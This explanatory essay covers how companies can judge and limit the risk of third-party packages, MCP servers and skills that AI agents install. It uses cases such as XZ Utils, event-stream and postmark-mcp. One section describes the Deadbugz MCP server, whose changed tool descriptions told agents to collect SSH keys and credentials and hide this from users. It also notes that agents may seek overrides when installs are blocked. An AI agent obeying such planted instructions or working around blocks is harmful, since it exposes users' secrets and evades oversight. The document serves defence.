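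Audits have the advantage of examining the code itself, but auditors can miss encrypted code, as in event-stream, or a script that appears only in the release archive, as in XZ Utils. Ten companies that import the same audit are relying on one review, so their agreement is another example of correlated signals. An honest newcomer also can't make anyone review an obscure package. That work falls on prospective users, and many will choose a package that has already been audited.

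### How much harm a good record should permit

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami limit the damage each account can do instead of trying to identify fakes. They designed their algorithm, the influence limiter (introduced in 2007), for websites that use people's ratings to predict what someone else will like.

1. Each time an account rates an item, the system records how far the rating moves the prediction for a particular user.
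2. If that user later rates the same item, the system works out whether the earlier rating made the prediction more or less accurate.
3. The account gains credit for improvements and loses it for errors.
4. The system then limits the account's influence so that its next rating can do no more harm than its credit plus a small allowance.

Each account's allowance is c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system is designed to withstand and c is the total net harm allowed. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new account can do 0.01 units of harm. An account that has done 3 units of good can do up to 3.01 units of harm, which leaves the site 0.01 units worse off. All 100 fake accounts together can do at most 1 unit of net harm.

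The limiter would still allow an attacker to build trust and then abuse it, but the attacker would first have to do almost as much good as the later harm. This works for ratings because the good and the harm are both changes in the accuracy of predictions. In software they aren't comparable. Two years of bug fixes and translations don't make up for secret access to other people's servers. The limiter also gets new evidence each time the user rates an item, whereas a harmless release is little evidence that the next one will be harmless. The idea of capping possible harm beforehand, and raising the cap only when the publisher has earned more trust, does still apply to software.

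The limiter also loses information from honest newcomers, because it partly ignores them until they have built up credit. The maximum loss per honest rater grows with log(n/c), so with c = 1, preparing for 1,000 fakes instead of 10 triples it. Resnick and Sami prove that no other algorithm can avoid this trade-off, and that a system that could withstand unlimited fakes would have to ignore everybody. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes another protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, with a worst-case cost per user that doesn't depend on the size of the community.

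### Which signals deserve the most weight

A signal deserves more weight if a patient attacker would struggle to fake it and if it concerns the code that is about to run. The ranking below is a judgment based on the cases and experiments above, because nobody has measured all of these signals against the same attacks.

| Rank | Signal | What a patient attacker would need | Connection to the code |
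|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reviewer the company knows has read this exact release | To deceive an expert who is looking for harm | Direct |
| 2 | A second, independent person must approve every release | To deceive or control a colleague at the moment of attack | Direct, if the colleague reads it |
| 3 | Many independent users have run this exact release for weeks | An attack that stays hidden or has few targets | Direct, but blind to dormant code |
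| 4 | An attestation links the release to public source code | To put the harmful code in the public source | Shows origin, not safety |
| 5 | A known company or person answers for the package | A real reputation to sacrifice, or a stolen account | Indirect |
| 6 | Established, independent projects depend on it | Months of useful work, or a takeover | Indirect |
| 7 | One project has accepted the maintainer's work for years | Time, and less labour than before | Indirect |
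| 8 | The account is old and the package has many versions | To wait, or to buy an old account | Almost none |
| 9 | Stars, downloads and the publisher's own description | A few minutes or a little money | Almost none |

Montaruli and colleagues rank one signal differently, the package's age. They count six months of existence among the four SourceRank measurements that are hardest to manipulate, along with dependent packages, dependent repositories and subscribers. A patient attacker can meet the age requirement by waiting, so this ranking makes sense only for attackers in a hurry. They also note that an attacker can publish extra packages that depend on the malicious one, so a user should count only dependents with established and unrelated maintainers.

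The order of the fourth and fifth places is debatable. A hostile owner can easily obtain an attestation, but it ranks above a known publisher because it puts the code where reviewers can find it. The reverse order might be reasonable for an MCP server that holds a company's payment data, because a payment company that publishes its own server would lose a great deal by betraying its customers, and outsiders may be unable to read the code it runs.

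The lower signals still matter when they look bad. A one-day-old package with no declared source, such as postmark-mcp, fails checks that almost any serious project eventually passes.

### Weigh the expected loss against the benefit

The same odds can justify installing one package and refusing another, because the damage each could do differs. Let B be the benefit of using the package, p the probability that it turns hostile while the company uses it, and L the loss if it does. On average, the package is worth installing if

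B > p × L.

For example, suppose the connection-pooling package would save a company $3,000 that it would otherwise spend on writing and maintaining its own code, and the company puts p at 1 in 5,000. If the application that runs the package can read the whole customer database, and losing that data would cost $20 million, the expected loss is $4,000, so the company should refuse the package. If the company instead gives the application a database account that can reach only the product catalogue, the possible loss falls to $200,000 and the expected loss to $40, so the package is worth installing.

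In the example, the company reduced its expected loss without learning anything new about the maintainer. To get the same result from better evidence alone, it would have to lower its estimate of p to 1 in 500,000, and no reputation signal supports an estimate that precise. Restricting the loss also makes errors in p matter less. If the true probability were 1 in 500, ten times the estimate, the expected loss would still be only $400.

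The formula works poorly when a loss would be ruinous. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $20 million can't treat that risk as a $4,000 cost, and it should refuse any arrangement in which one package could do that much damage. It should also add up losses across products, because a single hostile library could affect all of them on the same day.

#### Cap what the software can reach

The caps are ordinary security measures. An agent can test a new package in an isolated environment with no passwords. A tool that needs a cloud account can get a credential that covers one task and expires within an hour. A purchasing agent can have a spending limit, and an application that connects only to its own database doesn't need access to the rest of the internet.

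Some software can't be restricted this far, so admitting it requires stronger evidence. A connection-pooling library runs inside the application and has to use its database password, so it can't be restricted more tightly than the application itself. The XZ backdoor ran inside the program that controls logins, which needs broad powers to do its job. With permission only to send email, postmark-mcp could still have copied each outgoing message to its publisher, although it couldn't have read the rest of the mailbox.

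### Let exposure grow no faster than evidence

A company can turn this into a rule that sets the evidence required for each level of exposure. The levels below are an example, and a hospital would define them differently from a games studio.

| What the package can reach | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| An isolated test environment with no secrets | The correct name, and no match with known malware |
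| One application with no personal data | Automated checks, and a review of the release by a person or a separate tool |
| Customer data or lasting credentials | An audit from a known reviewer, and a publisher who requires two people for each release |
| The keys that sign the company's own software, or control of all its servers | No outside package gets this access alone |

A package moves up a level only when somebody produces the evidence for it. Time alone isn't enough, because a patient attacker can wait for exposure to grow. If six months without an incident automatically brought access to customer data, the attacker would know how long to wait. The last level has a ceiling for the same reason, so no amount of good behaviour gives a package the most valuable access.

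A tool's access often grows without anyone deciding to expand it. For example, a developer tries an MCP server on a test account, likes it, and connects the company's real account the following week. The installed tool still looks the same to the agent. The check therefore has to be done when permissions change as well as when the package is installed.

The company should also add up the permissions held by each publisher's tools. A publisher with 31 packages on npm, like the publisher of postmark-mcp, could supply several of the company's small tools. Even if each tool has modest permissions, together they may give the publisher a dangerous amount of access.

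### Add no dependency

Some requests don't need a new package. The programming language or a package the project already uses may provide the needed function, or the agent may be able to write it in 20 lines. As agents get better at programming, the benefit B in the formula shrinks for small packages, because B can't be more than the effort of doing without them.

Writing code instead of importing it removes the risk that an outside maintainer will turn hostile, but adds the risk of mistakes that nobody else will find or fix. This is a good trade for a function that pads text with spaces, but a poor one for encryption, where small errors are hard to see and widely used libraries have had years of expert attention. A compression library like XZ Utils is also too complex to rewrite casually, so its users couldn't have avoided the attack on it this way.

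The comparison has to include indirect dependencies. A package that saves 50 lines of code may bring in 30 others, each with its own maintainers, and any of them could carry malicious code, as flatmap-stream did. It is sensible to instruct the agent to state what doing without the package would take before it proposes an installation, so that a reviewer can see whether the alternative would take a minute or a day.

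### Allowlists, scores and human approval

A company can enforce its decisions in several ways, and honest newcomers pay a different price under each.

An **allowlist** is a list of the packages an agent may install. A program can enforce it without relying on the model's judgment, so a false package description can't lead the agent to install an unlisted package. It stops nearly all hasty attacks and invented package names. But event-stream and XZ Utils would have been on almost any allowlist, so an entry should name particular versions instead of approving everything a project publishes. Allowlists are also the hardest on new packages. An unlisted package gets no users at the company, so it has little chance of being noticed by someone who could add it. An attacker can avoid this obstacle by buying a package that is already listed.

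**Automated scores** are cheaper and cover far more software. The best known is Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It runs checks on a project's repository, scores each check from 0 to 10 and calculates a weighted average. The checks cover practices such as reviewing code before merging it, signing releases and fixing known vulnerabilities. OpenSSF weights each check by risk, with 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low.

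The average can mislead because a project with a dangerous flaw can score higher than a careful new one. The weights of the 18 standard checks add up to 105. Suppose a new project with one maintainer gets full marks on every check except three that it cannot yet pass. It gets zero for age because it is less than 90 days old, zero for code review because there is no second person to review changes, and zero for having contributors from two organisations. These three checks weigh 17.5 in total, so the project scores 8.3. Another project has full marks except for a zero on dangerous automated workflows, which attackers have often exploited. That check weighs 10, so the project scores 9.0. A company that required 8.5 would reject the first project and accept the second.

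OpenSSF warns in its documentation that an aggregate score gives a user no information about what a project does or doesn't do, and suggests checking for the particular behaviours the user cares about. A company worried about slow trust-building attacks might require code review and ignore the aggregate score.

Strict cut-offs would also exclude a lot of ordinary software. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an analysis in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored zero for maintenance. Some of these are abandoned, but others may be small, finished tools that need no changes. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) examined 172,999 npm repositories and couldn't get any Scorecard result for about 15% of them, even after running the tool locally. Treating a missing score as a failure would therefore penalize many honest maintainers.

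A high Scorecard score doesn't even reliably mean fewer known flaws. *DCI* (2026), a paper on measuring confidence in dependencies, describes a study in which each extra Scorecard point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The proposed explanation is that projects with better practices are more popular, so more people examine them and report flaws. Scorecard measures how carefully a project works, so a malicious maintainer like Jia Tan could still earn a high score.

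**Human approval** can account for things that a score can't. A person can accept a two-week-old package because they know its author, or notice that a calendar tool has no reason to request customer data. People can also be unfair, since approving a famous name is easier than reading an unfamiliar project. The larger problem is that a person asked about every installation would probably approve nearly all of them by habit, as Anthropic's users did with permission prompts.

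It makes more sense to reserve human review for the few decisions that could do serious harm. A program can remove packages that fail fixed rules before the agent sees them, and let the agent choose freely among the rest for isolated tests. A person would see a request only when a package needs real data or lasting credentials. The request would include the permissions the package needs, the reviews of that release and the consequences of doing without it. A newcomer's package could then enter at the lowest level on its first day without anyone's approval, and people could find out how well it works before deciding how far to trust it.

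## Check every update and change of control

A company that admits a package has judged one release of it, and in a long con the attack release usually comes later. The company therefore also needs a procedure for updates:

1. Pin the exact version, so that nothing changes until somebody proposes an update.
2. Wait until the new release has been public for a set time.
3. Compare the new release with the installed one and with its public source code.
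4. Look for new permissions, network connections and dependencies.
5. Check who controls the package. If that has changed, treat the update as a new admission.

A program can do most of this without consulting the agent's model. People are needed mainly to read the changes that the program flags.

### Pin the exact version

A pin restricts the package manager to one version of a package. A lockfile pins every direct and indirect dependency by listing its exact version. A good lockfile also records a hash for each package file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops.

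A version number alone is weaker, because the same label can later point to different contents. PyPI's incident report on the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks (2026) warns that `pip freeze`, a common way to record versions in Python, doesn't produce a real lockfile because it leaves out hashes. The report also advises developers to pin automated build steps to a commit identifier, since anyone with write access can move a tag to different code.

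The same report shows how much software isn't pinned. Attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. These versions received more than 119,000 downloads in about two and a half hours. PyPI estimates from the package's normal traffic that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically.

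A lockfile would also have protected existing users of event-stream. A project that locked its dependencies before 5 October 2018 would have kept the harmless version of flatmap-stream until somebody updated it.

Pinning a tool to one version doesn't show whether the next version is safe, but it keeps updates from installing unnoticed, so the company has a chance to apply the other checks first. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so a company that pins everything and never reviews its versions lowers its risk from bad updates but stays exposed to flaws that newer versions may have fixed.

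### Wait before installing a new release

Under a waiting period, the package manager ignores any version younger than a set age and installs the newest one that is old enough. This helps if somebody finds the attack during the wait. The table shows how long some malicious releases stayed public before someone removed or disclosed them.

| Malicious release | Time in public |
|---|---|
| lightning, 2026 | 42 minutes |
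| keyv, 2026 | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM, second attack of 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| LiteLLM, first attack of 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| axios, 2026 | About 3 hours |
| telnyx, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| TanStack, 2026 | 4 hours 35 minutes |
| Nx, 2025 | 4 to 5 hours |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days |
| flatmap-stream 0.1.1, 2018 | 52 days |
| Essential Plugin, 2025 | Eight months |
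| A PyPI package that stole cloud credentials, 2021 | Over three and a half years |

Five of the short times come from Jurković's *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (2026). The LiteLLM and telnyx figures for the first attack come from PyPI, and the Nx figure comes from *Dependency cooldowns*. The last row comes from *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages.

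A one-day wait would have stopped the first eight attacks. A seven-day or 30-day wait would have stopped the same eight. A company would have needed to wait about five weeks to stop the XZ backdoor by waiting alone.

The attacks discovered quickly were all hijacks of other people's packages, and malware that runs during installation is soon detected. In *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), Datadog Security Labs expects some attackers to delay their malware as waiting periods become more common.

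The short times are also a biased sample, because Jurković chose attacks with a proper published timeline, which excludes attacks that nobody has found. In October 2026, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described a campaign that had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023.

Registries now remove malware quickly once someone reports it. PyPI (2025) dealt with 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. But these times don't include the period before the report, which lasted 33 days for XZ Utils.

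#### Which tools support it

Waiting periods have spread quickly since September 2025. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists the tools that support them.

| Tool | Support for waiting |
|---|---|
| npm | Optional since version 11.10 (February 2026) |
| pnpm | Optional since 10.16 (September 2025), one day by default since 11.0 |
| Yarn, Bun | Optional since versions 4.10 and 1.3 (autumn 2025) |
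| pip, uv, Poetry | Optional in current versions |
| Bundler, for Ruby | Optional since 4.0.13 (June 2026) |
| Cargo, for Rust | Experimental since August 2026 |
| Go, Composer, NuGet, Dart | Under discussion |
| Maven, Gradle, Swift | No plans found |
| Dependabot, an update robot on GitHub | Three days by default, with security updates exempt |

Projects that delay updates usually wait seven days. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted a wait by April 2026. Of those that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. That may partly reflect a default. Warnings from security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and one such checker, zizmor, flags any wait shorter than a week.

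The setting can fail in small ways. For automated build steps on GitHub, Dependabot measures a version's age from the date of the underlying commit, so code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait immediately. Bundler doesn't apply the wait to versions that a lockfile already names, so an agent that can edit the lockfile could skip the wait.

A setting in one project also doesn't apply to install commands that an agent runs elsewhere. Jurković's company avoids this problem with a proxy, a server between all its machines and the public registries. The proxy hides npm and PyPI releases less than seven days old and blocks their download even if a lockfile specifies them. It also logs every download, so the company can see who installed a bad version. This suits agents, because an agent may look for an override when an install is blocked, and it has no access to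 the proxy's settings.

### Somebody has to go first

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait to update are relying on "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" to get hacked first.

William Woodruff, a security engineer who made an influential case for waiting in November 2025, replies that companies selling supply-chain security will find the malware, because they profit from spotting it early. He also expects that some people will always want the newest version. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports both sides of the argument.

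The hijacks give Woodruff a fair amount of support. The security company StepSecurity raised the alarm about TanStack 26 minutes after the first malicious release. For telnyx, reports from a pool of trusted reporters triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine. The evidence from LiteLLM is mixed. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload, and by then many machines had installed the malware.

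Paterson's objection is stronger for slow trust-building attacks. Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running it, and Jayden Seric noticed event-stream's odd warning in the same way. Scanners had detected neither attack in the weeks before that. If both men had waited two months for somebody else to find the problem, the attacks might have lasted longer.

A company that delays updates to its production systems can still help check new releases. It can run them early in an isolated test environment with no secrets, watch what they do, and report anything strange so that other users benefit from what it finds.

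Paterson would rather have the registry hold every release in an upload queue before anyone can install it normally. Meanwhile, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the maintainers. A notice would expose many hijacks, since the real owner would see a release they hadn't made, but in a long con the attacker might be the maintainer who receives it.

Debian already works roughly this way. New software normally spends two to ten days in Debian's unstable branch before moving to testing. The XZ backdoor still reached testing, so a queue, like a private waiting period, fails if nobody finds the problem in time.

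### Let urgent security fixes through

Waiting also delays security fixes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 20 urgent fixes a year, and each day of delay in installing one adds a 0.1% chance of a break-in. Delaying all 20 by a week adds about 0.14 break-ins a year. If a hostile update would otherwise reach the company once every 20 years, the wait prevents at most 0.05 a year. Applying the wait to every update would then do more harm than good. Exempting urgent fixes removes most of that harm while keeping most of the benefit.

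But a hostile maintainer could call a malicious release a security fix, as one reader pointed out under Brockmeier's article. Something close to this happened with XZ Utils. When the backdoor caused memory errors, Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix and another backdoored release.

The exemption should therefore depend on the version already installed. If somebody other than the publisher has confirmed a serious flaw in that version, the company can take the fix early. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, similarly lifts the wait when the locked version has a security advisory or its publisher has withdrawn it. Anyone can request an advisory, so an advisory doesn't prove the flaw is real, but a false one would draw attention to the release.

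An urgent fix should skip only the wait. Somebody can still read it the same day, and many fixes are short.

### Compare the new release with the old one and its source

Comparing two releases shows which lines an update adds, removes or changes. In Essential Plugin, this would have shown 191 new lines in a release whose note mentioned only a compatibility check. In postmark-mcp, it would have shown one new line with an unfamiliar email address. A reviewer could question either change without understanding the whole package.

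Comparing the package with its public source shows whether the release contains anything that isn't in that source. The comparison would have revealed the altered script in the XZ archive, along with many harmless files.

*Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) covers 24,944 recent updates of the most downloaded packages in four registries, using data from 2021. In 24.9% of the updates, the study's tool found a file or line that it couldn't trace to the source repository.

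| Registry | Updates that differed from their source |
|---|---|
| npm | 44.3% |
| PyPI | 38.5% |
| RubyGems | 9.1% |
| Crates.io, for Rust | 3.2% |

Most of the explanations are ordinary. For example, developers often write JavaScript packages in another language and publish the translated version, and Python packages may include compiled programs. The tool also failed on 26.4% of the updates it tried, usually because the repository didn't mark which commit belonged to the release.

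Flagging every difference would be useless for npm. A narrower rule would flag an update only when it contains unexplained files and the installed version doesn't. This would still produce false alarms, because about half of the packages with such files had them in only some updates. A company could also have a program rebuild the package from source and compare the results, where the project makes that possible.

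A perfect match also doesn't prove that anybody has read the code. In the median update, other people had reviewed only 27.2% of the changed code that the tool could trace. For npm, this figure is probably an underestimate because the tool couldn't trace translated files.

#### What scanners add

An automatic scanner looks for patterns common in malware, such as code that collects passwords and sends them to an unknown address. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested one for 37 days in two settings. Across 91,949 packages from PyPI, the scanner found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms a day. At a multinational company that monitored 1,596 packages, a much more sensitive configuration still raised only 1.24 false alarms a day.

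That is a manageable amount of work, and scanners are worth running on every update. These results don't show how well the scanner would detect a slow trust-building attack, since most malware on PyPI comes in new throwaway packages.

A language model can also compare two releases and explain the changes to a reviewer. It should receive the code without the publisher's release note, since models often treat publishers' claims as true.

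### Look for new permissions, connections and dependencies

Most updates don't need new capabilities. A package that formats dates has no obvious reason to start reading files or contacting a server, so an update that adds such behavior is a useful warning sign.

*Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that gives each npm package its own permissions. Three of the permissions cover access to the network, the file system and other programs. A fourth allows everything, and packages need it if they use language features that could get around the other limits.

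The researchers replayed three attacks: event-stream, the theft of npm passwords through the hijacked package eslint-scope, and electron-native-notify. The last was a long con in which the attacker published a useful package, waited until the Agama cryptocurrency wallet depended on it, and then released a malicious update. None of the three packages had needed any permissions in its last harmless version, so the system gave each malicious version none and blocked all three attacks.

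False alarms were rare. Of 5,042 updates in 2018 to the 100 most relied-upon packages and everything they depended on, only 27 (0.5%) needed more permissions than the version before. A developer could read each of those carefully.

The rule covers less software than these results suggest. The researchers inferred that 58.7% of all npm packages already needed the permission that allows everything, often because of a dependency. An attacker can make such a package malicious without requesting any new permissions. In 20 complete applications, 86% of updates were to packages of this kind. The rule would also have missed the XZ Utils attack, because the XZ Utils code ran inside a login service that already had all the access the attacker wanted.

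An update that adds a dependency should trigger a separate alert. Event-stream 3.3.6 contained nothing harmful itself, but it added flatmap-stream, a month-old package from an unknown publisher. The company should decide whether to admit each added dependency the same way it does for a package the agent requests directly.

### Treat a change of control as a new admission

When a project changes hands, the company should return to the admission decision and leave out everything that the previous owner earned.

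A program can watch for several signs:

- an account publishes a release of the package for the first time
- the list of maintainers or the author names in the files change
- the source repository moves to another owner
- the web address that supplies code or data changes hands.

These signs don't cover every change of control, because an owner can sell a whole company or hand over a password without changing any account name. Registries can also reassign package names. *CHASE* describes a PyPI policy that lets a new owner take over a package that nobody maintains.

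When one of these signs appears, the company can keep using the last version from before the change while it investigates. It can also ask the previous maintainer whether the handover was voluntary. Asking would expose a stolen account, but not a case where the maintainer was deceived into handing over the project. Dominic Tarr, for example, would have truthfully confirmed that he had given event-stream away.

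The company can read each release from the new publisher in full, ask the project to require a second approval, or move the package to a lower level of access. It can do any of these without accusing the new maintainer of anything.

A single check at the handover isn't enough. For XZ Utils, a reviewer would have had to continue the extra reading for eleven months after Jia Tan's first release and look inside the archive.

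### Ask again when a tool changes

A remote MCP server runs on its publisher's machine and sends the agent a list of its tools each time the agent connects. The publisher can therefore change the tools, their descriptions or the code behind them without releasing a new version.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server called productivity-suite that offered to format and summarise text, and at first did so correctly. After a client had used its tools three times, the server sent different tool descriptions. These contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and command history, and to hide this from the user. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, confirmed the change by sending the server harmless text.

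One GitHub account had proposed adding the server to 23 projects within 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. No project had merged its proposal when Pillar checked. The campaign was too quick to be a long con, but someone who had tried the server once and approved it would have been in the same position as a user of postmark-mcp.

Fogel recommends that the agent's software record a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it. In practice, this could work as follows:

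1. Save the exact names, descriptions, input fields and prompts that the server supplied, and calculate a hash of them.
2. Repeat the calculation whenever the server sends its list again.
3. If the hash has changed, keep the new text away from the model.
4. Show a person the old and new text side by side, and reconnect the tool only if they approve.

Fixed rules should also control sensitive actions, such as reading credentials or sending email, regardless of how the software is described. Attackers can make software behave well during a short inspection, so these rules have to apply throughout its use.

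A fingerprint of the descriptions doesn't detect changes to the code behind them. The harmful line in postmark-mcp presumably left its descriptions unchanged. If a server runs on the company's own machine, the company can pin and compare it like any other package. If it runs on the publisher's machine, the company can't see whether that machine sends copies of emails elsewhere, so the only reliable protection is to limit what the server receives.

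#### Skills that change after approval

For a skill, the company can keep its own copy and a hash of every file. This keeps the skill's instructions from changing unnoticed, but the outside software they load may still change. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless script relied on another package without specifying a version. If a malicious version of that package had later been released, it would have run the next time somebody used the script, even though the script's own files hadn't changed. A lockfile prevents this and takes little effort.

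Some skills also fetch instructions or data from a website, as money-radar did. No lockfile covers a web page that the publisher can edit. The company should refuse such a skill, replace the page with a saved copy, or accept that it is trusting the publisher again each time the skill runs. Unit 42 recommends watching a skill's network connections and comparing them with its documentation.

Marketplace screening doesn't replace these checks. ClawHub added two automatic scanners after researchers found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Unit 42 examined the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills still available. Two of them, including one that had passed its audit, installed password-stealing software on Macs using the same kind of false setup instruction as more than 300 of the earlier skills.

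Another skill, omnicogg, was still available in mid-May, although JFrog had publicly exposed it in March. A two-month waiting period might not have kept it out, because waiting helps only if someone acts on what is discovered in the meantime. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned their publishers after Unit 42 reported them.

The other two, money-radar and letssendit, worked without malware. Letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, and the operator then bought a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents. A scanner that looks for malicious code can easily miss this, because the harm comes from following the instructions. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of skills it examined, so these five don't show how common such skills are.

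### Replay the known attacks

The table applies each rule to the five main cases, to Deadbugz, and to one hijack (axios). "Yes" means that the rule would have blocked the attack or raised an alarm before the attack did any harm, though the person who saw the alarm might not have understood it.

| Case | Exact pin | Seven-day wait | Comparison with the old release or source | New permissions or connections | Change of control |
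|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Yes, until an update | No, public for 34 days | Yes, but extra build scripts are normal | No | Yes, 11 months early, with nothing harmful to find |
| event-stream | Yes, until an update | No, first warning after 24 days | Yes, a new dependency and then encrypted code | Yes | Yes, a month early |
| Essential Plugin | Yes, until an update | No, public for eight months | Yes, 191 new lines | Perhaps | Yes, about three months early |
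| polyfill.io | No version to pin | No | No release to compare | No | Yes, about four months early |
| postmark-mcp | Yes, until an update | Perhaps, gone within eight days | Yes, one new line | Only if the rule covers email recipients | No |
| Deadbugz | No version to pin | Yes, disclosed within two days | Yes, if the client compares tool descriptions | Yes, if reading credentials needs approval | No |
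| axios | Yes, until an update | Yes, found in about three hours | Yes, a new dependency | Probably | No, the attacker used the owner's account |

A seven-day wait would clearly have stopped the axios and Deadbugz attacks, which were quick. It would not clearly have stopped any of the five main cases. The malicious version of postmark-mcp would have passed the wait on 24 September 2025, and the package had disappeared by the next day, so whether the wait would have stopped that attack depends on a few hours that nobody has documented.

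The change-of-control rule triggers a warning in four of the five cases, usually months ahead. It is the only rule that does so for polyfill.io, though a website that had kept its own copy of the code would have been safe. Comparing releases also works in four of the five cases, but only if somebody reads the result. In XZ Utils, that person would have had to spot one altered build script among a lot of ordinary generated material.

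This replay makes the rules look better than they are, because I chose them knowing how the attacks worked. Saying that a company should have read the build script is easy once everyone knows the attack was there. A fairer test would be to write the rules down now and apply them, unchanged, to attacks that come to light over the next year.

### Measure false alarms on ordinary updates

A rule that flagged every update would get "yes" throughout the table. To measure how often a rule raises false alarms, the company has to run it on updates that were probably harmless. It can find these in the history of its lockfiles, which already records each version it has used.

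1. Collect all the updates from the past year.
2. Write each rule precisely enough for a program to apply, including any thresholds.
3. Run the rules on every pair of old and new versions, and count the alarms from each.
4. Have someone investigate a random sample of the alarms, and record how long each takes.
5. Repeat the count after changing a rule, using updates that played no part in the change.

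In 2,000 updates a year, a rule that flags any difference from the source would raise roughly 500 alarms, based on the average rate in the 2021 data. A rule that flags new permissions would raise roughly 11, based on the rate that Ferreira and colleagues found. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the source rule would require 125 hours of checking a year and the permission rule under three.

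Suppose that one update in 10,000 is hostile, and that each rule would flag 80% of hostile updates. Both numbers are invented. The source rule would then raise about 3,100 false alarms for every attack it caught, and the permission rule about 67. People might stay alert through 67 false alarms, but few would through 3,100. It would be better for a program to apply the source rule, discard the usual generated files, and send only the rest to a person.

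Nobody has to investigate a waiting period's refusals, but they can hold up work. Jurković's proxy refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days, and the ones he checked were normal releases of popular tools. The company should count how often such a refusal stopped someone from working and how often people asked for an exception. If staff or agents regularly get around a seven-day wait, a three-day wait that everyone follows would protect the company better, since it would still have stopped every hijack in the table of discovery times.
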